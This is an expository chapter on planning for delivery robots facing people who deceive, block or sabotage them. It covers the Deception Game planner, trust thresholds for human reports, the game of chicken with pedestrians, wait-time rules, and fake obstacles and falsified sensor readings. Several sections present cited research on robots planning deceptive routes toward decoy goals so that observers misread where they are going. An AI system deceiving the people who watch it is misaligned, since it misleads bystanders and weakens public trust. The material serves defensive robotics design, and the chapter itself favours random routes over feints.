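In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose a planner that keeps learning about people but allows for the possibility that they may be manipulating what it learns. The robot is a car, and the person crossing the road ahead of it is either a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, or someone on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle, who can reach 8 metres per second but only in one direction.

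The method first combines the physical situation and the robot's belief into one joint state, z = (x, b). Here x contains the positions and speeds, and b is the probability of each type. After the robot's action u_e and the person's action u_o, both parts change:

x' = f(x, u_e, u_o) and b' = f_L(b, y)

The function f describes the physical motion, y is what the robot observes, and f_L is the rule it uses to update its belief. The planner can use f_L to calculate how any behaviour would change the belief, just as it can calculate where the car will be after a turn. Hu and colleagues note that earlier safety methods held the belief fixed throughout the planning period.

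The next step limits what the person can do. The planner assumes that the person's next action fits at least one type θ to which it currently gives a probability of ε or more. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis. The set of actions the planner guards against is then:

Û(z) = all actions possible for any type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

The designer chooses ε according to how reliable the learning rule is. If ε is zero, the planner always guards against every type, which is ordinary worst-case planning. A type whose probability drops below ε can return if that probability rises again, and the planner accounts for this.

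Finally, the planner solves a version of the Isaacs equation, which describes the best play of two opponents who act step by step:

V(z) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u_e of min over u_o in Û(z) of V(z') } }

The innermost part resembles the recursion for robust planning, with a safety margin in place of a cost. The robot chooses the action that leaves it best off after the person's most harmful reply, and z' is the resulting joint state. The margin g(x) is negative if the car has hit the person or left the road, and ℓ(x) is zero or more once it has reached its destination. If V(z) is zero or more and the inference hypothesis holds, the robot can reach its destination safely whatever the person does. The full equation also accounts for the worst sensor noise and other disturbances.

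Because the robot's belief about the person's type is part of the state, either side may act just to change that belief. The person benefits from staying ambiguous because it keeps more actions open to them. In the simplest version, the robot compares the person's speed with the middle of each type's range, 0 for a pedestrian and 4 metres per second for a rider. Somebody moving at 2 metres per second in the rider's direction is equally far from both, so the belief doesn't change.

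The robot, in turn, may act to make the person reveal their type. In one simulated trial, the human alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements to keep both types plausible. When the car steered left, the human tried to block it by moving in a direction that only a pedestrian could take. The car then turned right and passed, because a pedestrian couldn't get back in time.

On the sidewalk, this planner would also stop guarding against an immediate block once the probability fell to 4%. But it would calculate that one second of movement typical of a blocker could raise the probability to about 8%, and that the man could then step into its path. So it would overtake him only at a speed that let it stop in time. A contingency planner that drops unlikely types, and then plans as if they could never return, would not leave this room to stop.

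### Results with simulated humans

Hu and colleagues compared four planners in 1,000 randomized trials of a simplified driving simulation. They set ε to 0.2 and tested one human who satisfied the inference hypothesis and another who violated it by acting like types with probabilities as low as 0.05.

| Planner | Failures, hypothesis holds | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time |
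|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely type only | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Worst case | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the hypothesis held, the Deception Game was as safe as worst-case planning and about a quarter faster. When the human violated it, the Deception Game failed only four fewer times in 1,000 trials than the contingency planner, a difference that could be due to chance.

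A larger simulation added nine possible destinations for the human and more realistic steering. The joint state then had 18 dimensions, too many to solve the game exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained approximate policies by reinforcement learning. Against a deceptive human who respected the hypothesis, the Deception Game failed in 5.7% of trials and the worst-case planner in 22.3%. When the human was free to violate the hypothesis, the Deception Game failed in 36.4% of trials and the worst-case planner in 8.1%. But the worst-case planner was so cautious that it completed fewer than one trial in six within the 10-second limit in both cases.

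The inference hypothesis rules out exactly the trick on the sidewalk, where the man switches from walking normally to blocking the robot without first raising its suspicion. The 36.4% figure shows how badly the method can do against such a person. All the humans were simulated, and the robot was a car that has to keep moving through traffic. A delivery robot travels far more slowly, so it loses less by always being ready to stop. It could use the threshold to decide how much delay to risk, for example when choosing whether to enter a narrow passage, while still planning for the worst case where a collision is possible.

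### A good record and one betrayal

The same trick can take weeks. A patient trickster would tell the truth until the robot relied on him and then lie once, when it mattered most, whereas the trickster in Vinanzi's experiment always lied.

Suppose that at first the robot treats every rate of truthfulness from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n true reports and no false ones, Bayes' rule gives this probability that the next report will be true:

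trust = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

Trust starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 after eight true reports. But the formula does not account for the stakes, and eight true reports about minor matters are weak evidence of whether a trickster will lie when that could ruin a delivery.

Requiring more trust before the robot relies on someone's reports makes a trickster wait longer, since reaching a trust level of 0.95 takes 18 true reports and reaching 0.99 takes 98. But it doesn't reduce the damage he can do once he is trusted, and it makes honest people less useful to the robot in the meantime.

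For example, a restaurant worker often tells the robot whether a shortcut is clear. Relying on a true report saves 2 minutes of checking. Relying on a false one usually delays the robot by no more than 5 minutes, but in one case in ten the delay could be as long as 40 minutes, because the robot could get stuck behind a gate that closes for the evening. The next table compares three rules for an honest worker who makes 50 reports.

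| When the robot relies on a report | True reports needed first | Time saved in 50 reports | Most that one lie can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust is at least 0.9 | 8 | 84 min | 40 min |
| Trust is at least 0.99 | 98 | 0 min | 40 min |
| Trust is at least 0.9 and a lie could cost at most 5 min | 8 | About 76 min | 5 min |

The last rule limits how much time the robot can lose to any one report. It gives up only 8 of the 84 minutes, because the robot still relies on most reports and checks only those where a lie would do serious harm. The trickster also gains nothing by waiting to lie. Three true reports after the robot starts to rely on him save it 6 minutes, which is more than his lie can then make it lose.

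Comparing expected costs does not replace the cap. A planner that minimises its average time relies on a report if the possible loss L, multiplied by the probability of a lie, is less than the 2 minutes it saves. That probability is 1 / (n + 2), so the condition is:

L < 2(n + 2) minutes

After 8 true reports the robot will risk up to 20 minutes, and after 98 it will risk up to 200. Each true report adds 2 minutes to the time the trickster can eventually take. Random spot checks don't solve this either, because someone who lies only on important occasions will pass nearly all of them.

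A person with a long record of true reports also loses the robot's trust slowly. After 98 true reports and one lie, the formula gives 99/101, or 98%. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot would believe 11 lies before it stopped relying on the person, and even with the cap, those lies could delay it by 55 minutes. So the designer should also limit the total time the robot can lose to any one person, for example to 10 minutes a month, and have the robot check everything that person says once they reach the limit.

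The robot can keep such records only for people it can identify without face recognition, such as restaurant staff or customers who report through an account. The cap should be zero for releasing the cargo, so that even someone with a perfect record still needs the code.

An opponent can also create a bad record, as in the week-long feint at the courtyard gate. To counter this, the robot should keep trying the gate occasionally. While the gate is shut, each attempt takes 5 minutes longer than going straight round the block, so trying on one trip in ten adds an average of half a minute per trip. Once the gate is open again, the robot will usually find out within a couple of dozen trips. It should choose these trips at random so that the opponent can't come back just for them.

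### What a route gives away

The robot's own movements also give people information. Someone who wants to meet it at the customer's door, or shut a gate before it arrives, has to work out where it is going. In a study that mentions delivery drones as a possible use, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, model how an observer does this. The observer assumes that the robot prefers short routes, though not perfectly, and compares its progress towards each possible goal G. On a map without random delays, their formula is roughly:

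P(G | path) ∝ P(G) exp( (d_G(start) − d_G(now)) / α )

P(G) is the observer's prior, d_G is the length of the shortest remaining route to G, and α is how much inefficiency the observer expects. Suppose customers A and B both live 10 blocks from the restaurant and are equally likely destinations. After two blocks, the robot is 8 blocks from A and still 10 from B. If α is 1 block, the observer gives A a probability of 88%. If α is 5 blocks, the same path raises it only to 60%.

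Savas and colleagues let the planner hide its goal in two ways. With exaggeration, the robot heads for a decoy, and the planner gives each position this cost:

f = 1 + P(true goal) − P(most likely decoy)

If the true goal is A and α is 1 block, moving two blocks towards A gives a cost of 1.76, and moving two blocks towards B gives 0.24. With ambiguity, the robot tries to keep all the goals equally likely, so the cost is the sum of the differences between their probabilities. In both cases, the planner uses linear programming to find the policy with the lowest total cost among those most likely to reach the true goal. If several policies are equally deceptive, it picks the fastest.

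In an online study, 320 participants each saw part of a path on a small grid and guessed its goal. Exaggerated paths caused about ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest path, and twice as many as an earlier method that improved the path step by step. Visiting the decoy first worked about as well as exaggerated paths in this layout, but did significantly worse in a second study with 240 participants and four possible goals. In that study, exaggerated paths and the step-by-step method caused similar numbers of wrong first guesses, but exaggerated paths did better when participants could also name a second choice.

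Hiding a goal takes time. Savas and colleagues planned trips on a map of Manhattan with real traffic speeds, and required the vehicle to arrive on time with at least 80% probability. The vehicle headed for a decoy goal first when the limit was 40 minutes, but took the shortest route when the limit was 30 minutes because there was no time for a detour.

Deception also fails if the observer expects inefficient routes, since then no path reveals much. Observers may often expect this of delivery robots, which already detour around construction and blocked sidewalks. The participants in these studies also knew all the possible goals, and their only task was to guess, while someone on the street may not care which customer is getting the food.

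### Observers who intervene or learn

An opponent who can block only certain places doesn't need to know the robot's exact goal, only which place to block. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, model an observer who can place one obstacle. The observer chooses the obstacle i with the highest expected cost to the robot:

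i* = the i that maximises Σ b(G) J(i, G)

Here b(G) is the observer's belief that the goal is G, and J(i, G) is the robot's cost to reach G if the obstacle is at i. The planner then chooses a path that leads the observer to place the obstacle poorly.

Suppose closing one passage adds 10 minutes to a trip to A and nothing to a trip to B, while closing another adds 6 minutes to a trip to B and nothing to a trip to A. If the observer believes the robot is going to A with probability b, the first passage is the better one to close when 10b is greater than 6(1 − b), or when b is above 0.375. A robot going to A only needs to get b below 0.375. In the earlier example, moving two blocks towards B reduces b to 0.12, so going any further towards B doesn't help.

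In grid simulations, planners of the kind Savas and colleagues proposed sometimes took the shortest path without hiding anything, or made detours to confuse the observer about goals that the obstacle could not affect. Suttle and colleagues' method mostly did better when the observer intervened during a critical period, when the robot's position strongly affected the observer's belief and the obstacle strongly affected the robot's costs. This period was steps 1 to 5 in one layout and steps 19 to 30 in the other. However, an older method that kept the goals ambiguous did better in the last part of the second period, after step 26. Outside these periods, the results were mixed.

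A neighbour who sees the robot every evening can learn its decoys too. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 400 trips, each with five possible goals. The observer, a neural network, saw the first 40% to 60% of each path and guessed the goal. After each trip, it received the full path and the true goal, and updated its model. Planners with a fixed style of deception fooled it at first, but it soon learned which goals their detours led to.

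Cao and colleagues' planner adapts after every trip. After every second trip, it also adjusts the policy from which it starts adapting, based on how the observer has been changing. The aim is to anticipate the observer's next update instead of always reacting to the last one. The observer assigned a lower probability to the robot's true goal with this planner than with any of the four others tested, though this planner's paths were slightly longer. In a further test, a pirate used the observer's predictions to chase the robot. As the observer gained experience, the pirate caught the robot more often with every planner, but the rate rose most slowly with Cao and colleagues' planner.

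Their planner receives the observer's predictions after every trip, whereas a delivery robot has no access to what a neighbour expects. None of the four planners in the comparison simply drew a route at random from a fixed set, as the mixed strategy in the two-route example does. That strategy is probably a better starting point for a delivery company, because it needs no information about the observer and its guarantee holds however many trips the neighbour watches.

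### Pedestrians also need to read the robot

A robot that is harder for opponents to predict is usually harder for other pedestrians to predict as well, and those pedestrians need to know whether it is about to turn, stop or let them pass. A feint that makes a prankster move the wrong way can do the same to someone with a cane or on a mobility scooter.

A robot can use nearly the same planning methods to hide its goal or reveal it. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, count how many goals an observer still considers possible after watching a plan. A plan that hides the goal leaves at least k possibilities, and a legible one leaves at most j. For example, to show that it is building a chair and not a table, a robot should start with the seat, since both have legs. One search procedure finds both kinds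 of plan, but deciding whether a suitable plan exists can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, point out that a machine can use the same models of people's thinking to explain itself or to deceive them.

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, plan for friendly and hostile observers at the same time. With n possible goals, they score a plan by its goal difference:

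GD = (goals the opponent still considers possible − goals the friend still considers possible) / (n − 1)

A score of 1 means that the friend knows the goal and the opponent has ruled nothing out. In the paper's example, there are two packages at factory A and two at factory B, and a truck has to deliver two of the four, which gives six possible pairs. The friend can read barcodes that show which factory a package came from. The opponent can't tell the packages apart, so it still considers all six pairs possible whichever two the truck loads. If the truck loads one package from each factory, the friend has four possible pairs left, and the score is (6 − 4) / 5 = 0.4. If it loads both packages from A, the friend knows the pair, and the score is (6 − 1) / 5 = 1.

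This works only because the friend has information that the opponent lacks. As Kulkarni and colleagues note, if both have the same sensors, the planner can't help the friend without also helping the opponent. A pedestrian and a prankster on the same sidewalk see the same robot, so it can't move in a way that is clear to the pedestrian but confusing to the prankster.

They need different information, however. A pedestrian needs to know what the robot will do in the next few seconds. At 5 miles per hour, it travels about 7 metres in three seconds. Someone who wants to wait at the customer's door needs to know the destination minutes in advance. The robot can therefore signal every turn and stop clearly, keep the address off its screen and choose at random between routes of similar length. The customer and the remote operator can follow the trip through the company's app, which is the separate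 source of information that the method requires.

Random routes are also easier to justify than feints. Savas and colleagues warn that deception could undermine public trust in robots, and driving towards a decoy adds traffic to a street where the robot has nothing to deliver. A robot that picks its route at random keeps its plans private without pretending to go somewhere else.

A prankster a few steps ahead of the robot can still use its turn signal to get in its way. Hiding the signal from him would hide it from everyone else nearby, so designers should accept this risk.

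## Responding to people who block the way

A prankster who knows that a delivery robot must not touch him can block it for as long as he likes by standing in front of it. The planner can't make him move, so it can only decide how long to wait, whether to ask for help, and where else to go.

### Chicken with a player who cannot threaten

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves loses. If neither swerves, both lose far more. A robot and a pedestrian play a slow version of this game when they reach a narrow gap from opposite sides. In an invented example, whoever gives way loses 10 seconds, and a collision is as bad for each of them as losing 1,000 seconds.

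| | Person gives way | Person goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot gives way | Both lose 10 s | Robot loses 10 s, person loses nothing |
| Robot goes | Person loses 10 s, robot loses nothing | Both lose 1,000 s |

A person loses 1,000 seconds in a collision with the robot and 10 by giving way, so giving way is the better choice only if the robot goes ahead more than 1% of the time. A small chance of the robot going ahead is therefore enough to make the person hesitate. If the robot and the person each went ahead 1% of the time, they would collide in one encounter in 10,000. But if the robot always yields, the person loses no time by going ahead. If 50 people on a trip all worked this out, the robot would lose more than eight minutes.

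*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) argues that pedestrians often let cars pass, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. They know that a driverless car doesn't pose this risk, so they can step out wherever it has room to brake. Millard-Ball predicts that driverless cars will be slow in dense city centres, and that planners will have to choose between fencing pedestrians in and giving them more of the street. His argument is a thought experiment, and UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* reports that he had not yet managed to step in front of a driverless car because he always noticed them too late.

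Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, extended the game to an approach that takes several turns. The vehicle is y squares from the point where the two paths cross, and the pedestrian is x squares away. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square or two. The value v of a position, meaning the result each side can expect if both play well, depends on the four positions that could come next:

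v(y, x) = value of the game with outcomes v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1) and v(y−2, x−2)

The calculation works backwards from the end, where either somebody has passed or the two have collided. In the best strategies, each player chooses at random whether to slow down, and the probability of slowing down rises towards one half as they get closer. Three squares out, two players who both slow down will collide, as will two who both speed up, because the model doesn't let anyone stop. Each therefore does best to slow down about half the time. Once one slows down and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first and the contest is over.

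If people can tell what a vehicle will do only from its position, the best strategies always include some chance of a collision. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, conclude that a perfectly safe vehicle will make no progress. They suggest that smaller penalties, such as sounding a horn at pedestrians or spraying them with water, could replace the threat of hitting them. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, consider a milder penalty, in which the vehicle makes people uncomfortable by coming close.

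Threatening a collision does not suit a delivery robot. The planner already rules out contact, and Pennsylvania law requires the robot to give way. In Camara and Fox's model, the side that a collision would hurt more yields more often. On a sidewalk, a threat would therefore work best on small children and people who are unsteady on their feet, because they have the most to fear from a 150-pound machine. It would work less well on a confident prankster who knows that the robot will brake.

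### How often people take advantage

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of the sequential game with a real vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers crossed the path of a small self-driving car 20 times. The car followed the game's strategy, which sometimes meant not slowing down, although a person on board could cut the power at any time. For safety, the car moved at only 0.2 metres per second and the volunteers had to take very small steps.

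The pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested situations and the car in 43%. These shares are weak evidence of how well the threat worked, because the experimenter started the car closer after a pedestrian won and further away after one lost, which pushes the result towards an even split. The experiment also had no comparison with a car that always yielded.

Soni and Fox found that the points at which volunteers slowed down were best explained by assuming they treated a collision as equivalent to losing only 3 seconds. The volunteers may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, since they had little reason to expect an injury. Three of them pushed on until the person on board had to stop the car. All three said afterwards that they had done it on purpose to test the emergency stop, and that they would have been less aggressive without it. Millard-Ball would predict this behaviour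 from people who know that a machine will stop.

An earlier experiment suggests that threats are even weaker when people are having fun. Camara and colleagues had eight pairs of people play the sequential game on a board. The players cared more about saving time than avoiding crashes, perhaps because they were thinking about winning. Collisions increased when the researchers offered two chocolates for passing first and one for passing second, even though neither player got chocolate after a collision.

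In trials on real streets in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, driverless minibuses stopped for any obstacle. After a few days, some pedestrians seemed to have learned this and began stepping out on purpose, about once every three hours according to Camara (2021). Some did it for fun and made commuters late for work. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues analysed 22 hours of video from these trials for *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*. At one case every three hours, the video would contain about seven cases, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

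In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues at Stanford (2020) collected examples from road studies in which a car only appeared to be driverless. They called what some people did to the car griefing, a term for harassing other players in online games. The behaviour ranged from playful to aggressive, and the researchers believed theirs was the first public video of it. Like the TikTok videos of delivery robots, these examples show what people may try but not how often.

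The evidence supports the claim that anyone can stop a machine that always yields, but not the prediction that everyone will. One deliberate obstruction in three hours on a public road is only a nuisance, and Serve's robots, which also give way to pedestrians, complete nearly all their deliveries. Most people have somewhere to be and gain nothing by holding up a robot. So a designer can let the robot yield every time and concentrate on the few people who then refuse to move. The sequential game doesn't help with these people because it doesn't include standing still as an option.

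### Children in an Osaka mall

In the most detailed study of people blocking a robot, Dražen Brščić and colleagues (2015) had a remotely operated social robot, Robovie 2, patrol a shopping complex in Osaka. When somebody stood in its way, the robot politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't, it turned and went the other way. IEEE Spectrum reports that some children still kept blocking the robot on purpose and often went on to hit or kick it. Having the robot talk back didn't help much either; one child called it an idiot eight times.

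The researchers recorded 185 interactions with children, of which 19, or about 10%, were abusive. Abuse happened mostly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. From these records, the team built a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(abuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3.084 + 0.5935n + 0.003218t

Here n is the number of other children present and t is the length of the interaction in seconds. In this model, each additional child multiplies the odds of abuse by about 1.8, as much as three more minutes of interaction would.

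| Other children | After 30 seconds | After 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 23.0% | 28.6% |

The paper gives a probability of 0.048 for a 30-second interaction. The formula produces this figure only when no other children are present (n = 0), so n excludes the child who is interacting with the robot. Anyone who reuses the model and counts that child would nearly double the estimate for every encounter, in this case to about 0.084.

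To use the model, the robot needs to predict who will be around it. For each place the robot could go, the planner runs 50 simulations of how pedestrians will move over the next 60 seconds. It can then steer the robot away from places where the model predicts abuse. In practice, the robot moves away from people shorter than 1.4 metres, whom it classifies as children, and towards taller people or a busier area, where an adult might step in.

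In a field test at the mall, children abused the robot in 7 of 31 interactions (23%) without the planner and in 1 of 26 (4%) with it. This difference depends on only eight cases of abuse. Chance alone would divide eight cases between the two conditions at least this unevenly about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.06), which just misses the usual 5% threshold. One more case of abuse with the planner would have raised that figure to about 16%. The test also assumes that the interactions are independent, which they may not be, because children in the same group influence each other.

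The robot's average speed rose from 261 to 321 millimetres per second with the planner, presumably because children held it up less often. But the robot was only patrolling, so it lost nothing by going somewhere else. A delivery robot that retreats moves further from its customer, so a higher average speed might not mean faster deliveries.

The coefficients describe children around a talking robot in one mall, so a sidewalk planner shouldn't use them. But a delivery company could fit the same kind of model to its own logs and use that in its planner, with the number of people standing around the robot and the length of the stop as inputs. The company would need many more than 19 cases to add a third or fourth input with any confidence.

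### How long to wait

Even with a good forecast, the robot will sometimes face somebody who doesn't move. The planner then has to choose between waiting and going round, even though the length of the wait is unknown.

Suppose that 90% of the people who block a robot stay for 40 seconds on average, and the other 10% stay for 240 seconds on average. Within each group, the stays are exponentially distributed, so a person's chance of leaving in the next second is the same however long they have already been there. That chance is about 1/40 in the first group and 1/240 in the second. Going around the person takes 90 seconds. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for delivery robots.

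Waiting one more second delays the robot by a second, but it avoids the 90-second detour if the person leaves in that time. If h is the probability that the person leaves during that second, waiting is worthwhile while 90h is greater than 1, so the robot should go round once h falls below 1/90.

The probability falls because those who are still there after a minute are more likely to belong to the patient group. If w is the probability that the person does, then:

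h = (1 − w)/40 + w/240 and w/(1 − w) = (1/9) e^(t/48)

At the start, w is 10% and the probability h that the person leaves in the next second is 2.3%. After a minute, w has risen to 28% and h has fallen to 1.9%. After 48 × ln 18 seconds, or about 139 seconds, w reaches two thirds and h is exactly 1/90.

The next table compares this rule with others. The last column shows how much time the robot can lose if the person never moves.

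| When the robot goes round | Average time lost | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 90 s | 90 s |
| After 60 s | 58 s | 150 s |
| After 90 s | 54 s | 180 s |
| After 139 s | 53 s | 229 s |
| After 300 s | 56 s | 390 s |
| Never | 60 s | No limit |

How long the robot should wait before leaving depends on the length of the detour. If the detour takes less than about 44 seconds, the robot should take it at once. If it takes 180 seconds, the robot should wait almost four minutes first. If it takes more than 240 seconds, the robot should never take it, because even a patient person will, on average, leave sooner than that.

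The same rule applies whatever the person's reason for standing there. A tourist and a protester both get 139 seconds, and neither faces an accusation. This matters because someone who stays for a long time may be innocent, such as a parent trying to calm a child.

A designer who replaces the invented figures with averages from real logs can underestimate how long people stay. If the robot always leaves after 139 seconds, the log records 139 seconds for everyone who would have stayed longer, and the average comes out at 45 seconds when the true figure is 60. The analysis has to treat these entries as "at least 139 seconds", which standard methods for incomplete durations can do. Letting a few robots occasionally wait longer also helps.

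### When the blocker knows the rule

The calculation assumes that the length of a person's stay is random. But someone who has watched the robot a few times can stand there for 139 seconds and walk off as it turns away, delaying it by 229 seconds. If the robot instead leaves after 90 seconds, the delay is at most 180 seconds and the average encounter is only about 1.4 seconds longer, so this is probably the better rule wherever anyone might be timing the robot.

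The robot waits 90 seconds, which is also how long the detour takes, so it never loses more than twice the minimum time, even if every estimate of how long people stay is wrong. If the person leaves within 90 seconds, the robot has lost no more than it had to. If he stays longer, the robot loses 180 seconds, when it could have lost only 90 by taking the detour at once.

A blocker can get around any fixed limit, however. He can step aside after 85 seconds, let the robot roll forward a little and step in front of it again. If the clock restarts at every stop, he can keep the robot on the same block all afternoon without triggering the detour. The planner should therefore add up the time the robot has spent stopped on that stretch of sidewalk, no matter who blocked it, since two friends could otherwise take turns.

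The robot can also make its departure hard to predict by drawing a new waiting time for each encounter. The best distribution for this purpose favours the later part of the 90 seconds:

f(t) = e^(t/90) / (90(e − 1)), for t between 0 and 90

With a random limit, the robot waits 52 seconds on average before it gives up, and a person who refuses to move delays it by an average of 142 seconds instead of 180. But ordinary encounters take longer, because the robot often leaves just before the person would have moved. With the invented mix of people, the average time lost rises from 54 to 63 seconds. A random limit is only worth using where the logs show that somebody keeps timing the robot.

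Some people block the robot to make it take a detour. A thief, for example, might want to send it down an alley where a friend is waiting. Choosing at random among several detours, as with the routes earlier, makes this trick less reliable. Other people move along with the robot, as the protester Carolyn Marvin did with the robots she blocked. A 90-second detour around the block won't get the robot past someone who follows it, because they will block it again on the next street. If the same person is in front of the robot again after a detour, the planner should stop trying to get past and let a person at the company decide what to do.

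### Asking, retreating and calling for help

Waiting and going round are the quietest responses. The others involve more people, and each of them gives an opponent something to work with.

| Response | Where it helps most | How an opponent can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | People who haven't noticed the robot or will soon move on | Stay, or keep coming back |
| Ask | People who would move if they knew they were in the way | Enjoy the reaction and wait for the next one |
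| Go round | People who stay in one place | Send the robot where somebody is waiting |
| Retreat towards people | Unsupervised children | Herd the robot in a chosen direction |
| Sound an alarm | Somebody forcing the bin or carrying the robot off | Set it off repeatedly until everyone ignores it |
| Call the remote operator | Cases where the robot can't tell what is going on | Keep the operator busy |

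A polite request takes little time and could save a lot. Suppose that asking halves the average stay of the 90% who are not especially patient, from 40 to 20 seconds, and has no effect on the rest. The average loss then falls from 53 to 32 seconds. The best time to leave also falls, from 139 to 86 seconds, because someone who stays after a request is more likely to be staying on purpose. A company could easily measure whether requests have such an effect on a sidewalk by having its robots ask in a random half of encounters.

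The robot should probably ask only once or twice. In Osaka, requests didn't deter children who were determined to block the robot, and children who are curious about its reactions may stay to hear another request. The robot should say something like "Excuse me, could I get past?" rather than tell people to stop blocking it, because most people in its way aren't blocking it on purpose and may just be looking at a phone.

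Retreating towards adults makes sense when children block a robot, because an adult may know them or feel responsible for them. There is less reason to expect it to work on adults, since someone filming a prank may welcome a bigger audience. The height rule used in Osaka would also cause trouble on a sidewalk, because people in wheelchairs are usually below 1.4 metres too. Treating every wheelchair user as a likely attacker would be insulting, and the robot might cut across their path as it turned away. Once children discover that the robot retreats from them, they can steer it wherever they like by choosing which side to approach from.

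It is uncertain how much the robot can rely on bystanders. In San José, they rescued robots that were stuck or had fallen over, but telling a stranger to leave a robot alone is harder than righting it, because it may start an argument. Researchers have begun to run experiments, including one with 48 participants, on whether a robot can encourage people nearby to defend it. Volunteers in a study may be more willing to step in than someone alone on a dark street, because they have less to fear from an aggressor.

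Alarms like those on Serve's robots are best reserved for attacks on the robot or its cargo. Harmless people rarely pry at the lid, but they often stand in front of robots, so an alarm triggered by blocking would mostly startle them and disturb anyone sleeping nearby.

Remote operators can distinguish cases that the planner can't. A person on the ground in front of the robot may be protesting or may have collapsed, so the robot should call an operator immediately. If someone is just standing there, an early call wastes the operator's attention. With the invented mix of people, when the robot makes no request, 64% of blockers are still there after 20 seconds but only 16% after 90. Calling at 90 seconds instead of 20 therefore gives operators a quarter as many cases, and those are the ones in which a human decision is most likely to be useful.

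Each operator covers several robots, so a few friends who block different robots at the same time could leave another robot waiting at a crossing for help. Calls about blocking should therefore rank below calls about crossings, injuries and theft in the queue. The robot also needs a safe fallback if nobody answers, usually taking the detour or staying where it is with the bin locked.

The operator can send the robot home and have a courier bring the order. The operator can also decide whether to involve the police, though Serve says it very rarely involves them. The planner shouldn't make that decision on its own. It can record the time, place and length of the stop for the operator, but a long stop is poor evidence of an offence.

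## Handling staged scenes and planted instructions

Someone who blocks a robot in person has to stay there for as long as the trick lasts, but a barricade or false notice keeps working after the person has left, and it affects every robot that passes. The robot has nobody to question, so the planner must compare its sensor readings with the information it already has.

### Objects placed in the way

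*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) showed that harmless roadside objects, such as cardboard boxes and bicycles, could make driverless-car software stop or give up a manoeuvre. The objects left the road clear, but the planners' rules were too cautious to let the car pass. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Szvoren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises a later study in which small changes to a robot's surroundings raised planning failures to 95% and collisions to 90%.

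In the experiments, the attacker aimed only to delay the robot, because a delay attracts less attention than a breakdown. The robot planned its route with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path on a map. The attacker tested an obstacle at each point along the planned path and chose the position that caused the longest detour.

| Setting | Average delay | Increase in trip time |
|---|---|---|
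| Simulated warehouse | 17.8 s | 36% |
| Real robot, tunnel | 10.1 s | 86% |
| Real robot, turn | 0.2 s | 2% |
| Real robot, T-wall | 1.6 s | 10% |

The delay depended mostly on whether the robot had another route. Each layout had only three runs with the attack and three without, so the smallest difference may be due to chance.

These obstacles existed only in software. A malicious program wrote them into the robot's cost map, its record of where it can drive, and the attacker knew the map, the start and the destination. A robot could detect a fake obstacle of this kind by looking at the spot and finding clear floor. A real cardboard box would pass that check and could delay the robot longer, because the robot might discover it only on arrival and have to turn back.

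Szvoren and colleagues did not test any defences, but a designer can use the same search to find a route's weak points. In an invented example, one route takes 10 minutes, and a single box in its narrowest passage adds 12 minutes. Another route takes 11 minutes, and the worst-placed box adds 2 minutes. If somebody blocks the worst spot on either route with probability q, the average times are 10 + 12q and 11 + 2q minutes. The second route is faster on average only if q is above 0.1, so the robot can keep using the narrow passage unless the logs show that it is often blocked.

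If robots share a map and one robot's report of a blocked passage never expires, a box that stood there for ten minutes can divert the whole fleet for days. The planner should therefore give a report less weight as it ages. Suppose the probability that a passage is blocked starts at 95%, and one blockage in ten clears each hour. After six hours, the probability is 0.95 × 0.9⁶, or about 50%. The drawback is that robots will make an occasional wasted trip to a passage that is still blocked.

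### False readings that lead to a decoy

An opponent can also mislead the robot about where it is. Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025), in *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*, calculated how much damage a few false readings could do. Their robot carries an item from one corner of a five-by-five grid to the opposite corner. It can't observe its position directly, so it relies on seven sensors. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time.

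Before the trip, the attacker swaps some of the readings, so that whenever the robot should receive reading o it receives α(o) instead. Each swap has a cost c, and the attacker has a budget B:

maximise over α: P(robot reaches the decoy | α), subject to Σ c(o, α(o)) ≤ B

The decoy in this example is a hazardous cell in the middle of the grid. Without interference, the robot enters it with probability 8.5%. Altering one reading raises this to 72.0%, and altering two raises it to 86.1%. Altering four raises it to 86.4%, and altering more than four has no further effect.

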